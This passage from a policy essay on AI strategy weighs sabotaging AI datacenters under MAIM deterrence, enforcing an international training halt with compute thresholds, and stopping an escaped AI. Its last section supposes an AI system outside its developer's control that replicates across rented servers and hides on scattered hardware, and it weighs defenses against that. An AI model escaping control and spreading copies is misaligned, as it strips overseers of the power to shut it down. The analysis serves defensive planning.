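Mazarr worries most that MAIM would make both sides watch each other so nervously that a misunderstanding could start a war. He also thinks it gets the lesson of nuclear deterrence backward. During the Cold War, both superpowers had protected weapons that could survive a first strike, so neither could gain by attacking first. MAIM instead depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable.

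Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence would tempt states to attack each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They argue that agreed limits and a series of smaller steps before open attack would make a sudden war less likely. This fairly answers the claim that MAIM creates the tension, but is less convincing against Mazarr's point about vulnerability. MAIM discourages countries from protecting their projects, even though protection would reduce the temptation to strike first.

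Mazarr would rather the US and China promised not to attack each other's AI and made their datacenters harder to destroy by hiding, dispersing and defending them. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, in some fields long before others, so there would be no single moment when one country could take over. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI industry and defenses against new AI-enabled weapons.

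The two sides of this debate therefore want different kinds of datacenters. Delaney notes that someone who favors MAIM might build them in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could see what was going on. Someone who wants the US to race ahead would protect the sites and invest in training across several of them.

Brookings warns that protecting datacenters with reinforced buildings, underground sites and air defenses is expensive and may not be enough against a long campaign of cheap drone attacks or the loss of outside power. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier datacenters are too big and produce too much heat to put underground easily. Spreading the hardware over several campuses may be more practical.

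### Enforcing an international halt

Destroying a datacenter could have a longer-lasting effect if most countries had agreed to stop developing more powerful AI. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke its rules.

The main difference from a race is that the violator would have trouble replacing its losses. In the earlier example, a country that lost 90 of its 100 units of computing had 210 a year later. Under an effective halt on chip sales to that country, it would still have 10.

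MIRI says this plan assumes that other countries can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. It therefore suggests drawing the line much earlier than MAIM does, at the production of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them. The time needed for training supports this advice. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% of their peak speed, different clusters would reach the ban at very different times:

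| Cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days |
| 1,024 B300s | 13 days |
| 16 H100s, the treaty's limit outside monitored sites | 5 years |

Three days is very little time to discover an illegal training run, agree on a response and carry it out. An attack would also come too late if the violator had already copied the finished weights to another site. Assembling 10,000 chips takes much longer than three days, so inspectors have a far better chance of acting before training starts.

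A halt would still leave many chips in use. A government that withdrew from it could switch its datacenters from serving customers to training. If a large country with dozens of these sites withdrew, the other members would face the same military problem as in a race, including the danger of nuclear war. The other members would have the greatest advantage against a small country or a company with one large site.

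The limits would also weaken over time unless governments lowered them. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then three years from now a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP can today.

MAIM and an international halt could reinforce each other. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that suspicious rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. The threat of sabotage could enforce the halt, and a treaty would make it clearer what triggers sabotage and give it wider support than a rival acting alone would have.

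### Stopping an AI that is already running in many places

Another possible aim is to stop an AI system that has escaped its developer's control and is running on computers around the world. Mazarr expects growing AI capabilities to lead to a series of incidents, some involving AI systems that cause harm on their own. He doesn't think countries could solve such problems by attacking each other's datacenters. In the strategy proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, too, AI agents let loose in the world are dealt with under nonproliferation, the part meant to keep dangerous AI from spreading, rather than under MAIM.

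Delaying the next model helps little here. The defenders have to stop every running copy and prevent anyone from starting another. Suppose 100 copies of a system of K3's size are running, each on a server with eight B300s, and the defenders shut down 90 of them. If every running copy can start one more each day, the remaining 10 will become 20 after one day, 80 after three and 160 after four.

The files could spread quickly, but suitable hardware would be harder to find because each new copy needs a server worth about $500,000. Cloud companies could therefore slow the system down a great deal by checking who is renting their accelerators and closing suspicious accounts. The system could move to older or scattered machines, but it would run much more slowly there. A smaller model with some of the same abilities would be easier to hide.

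In most cases nobody would need to destroy a datacenter, because its owner could turn off the servers running the model. That would stop those copies just as surely, and the owner could erase the hardware and use it again. Most owners would presumably cooperate once they knew what was running on their machines. An attack would make sense only if an owner refused or had lost control of the site, and it could also disrupt banks, hospitals and other customers that use the datacenter.

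Delaney's list of possible attacks in a conflict between the US and China ends with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would damage electronics across the continental United States. Even after such an attack, copies of a model on other continents could keep running, and stored copies would survive.

The prospects are much better if the system hasn't left the datacenter where its developer trained it, because shutting down that one site could then be enough. The developer would have to be sure that neither a person nor the system had sent the weights elsewhere, which is another reason to limit outgoing connections.
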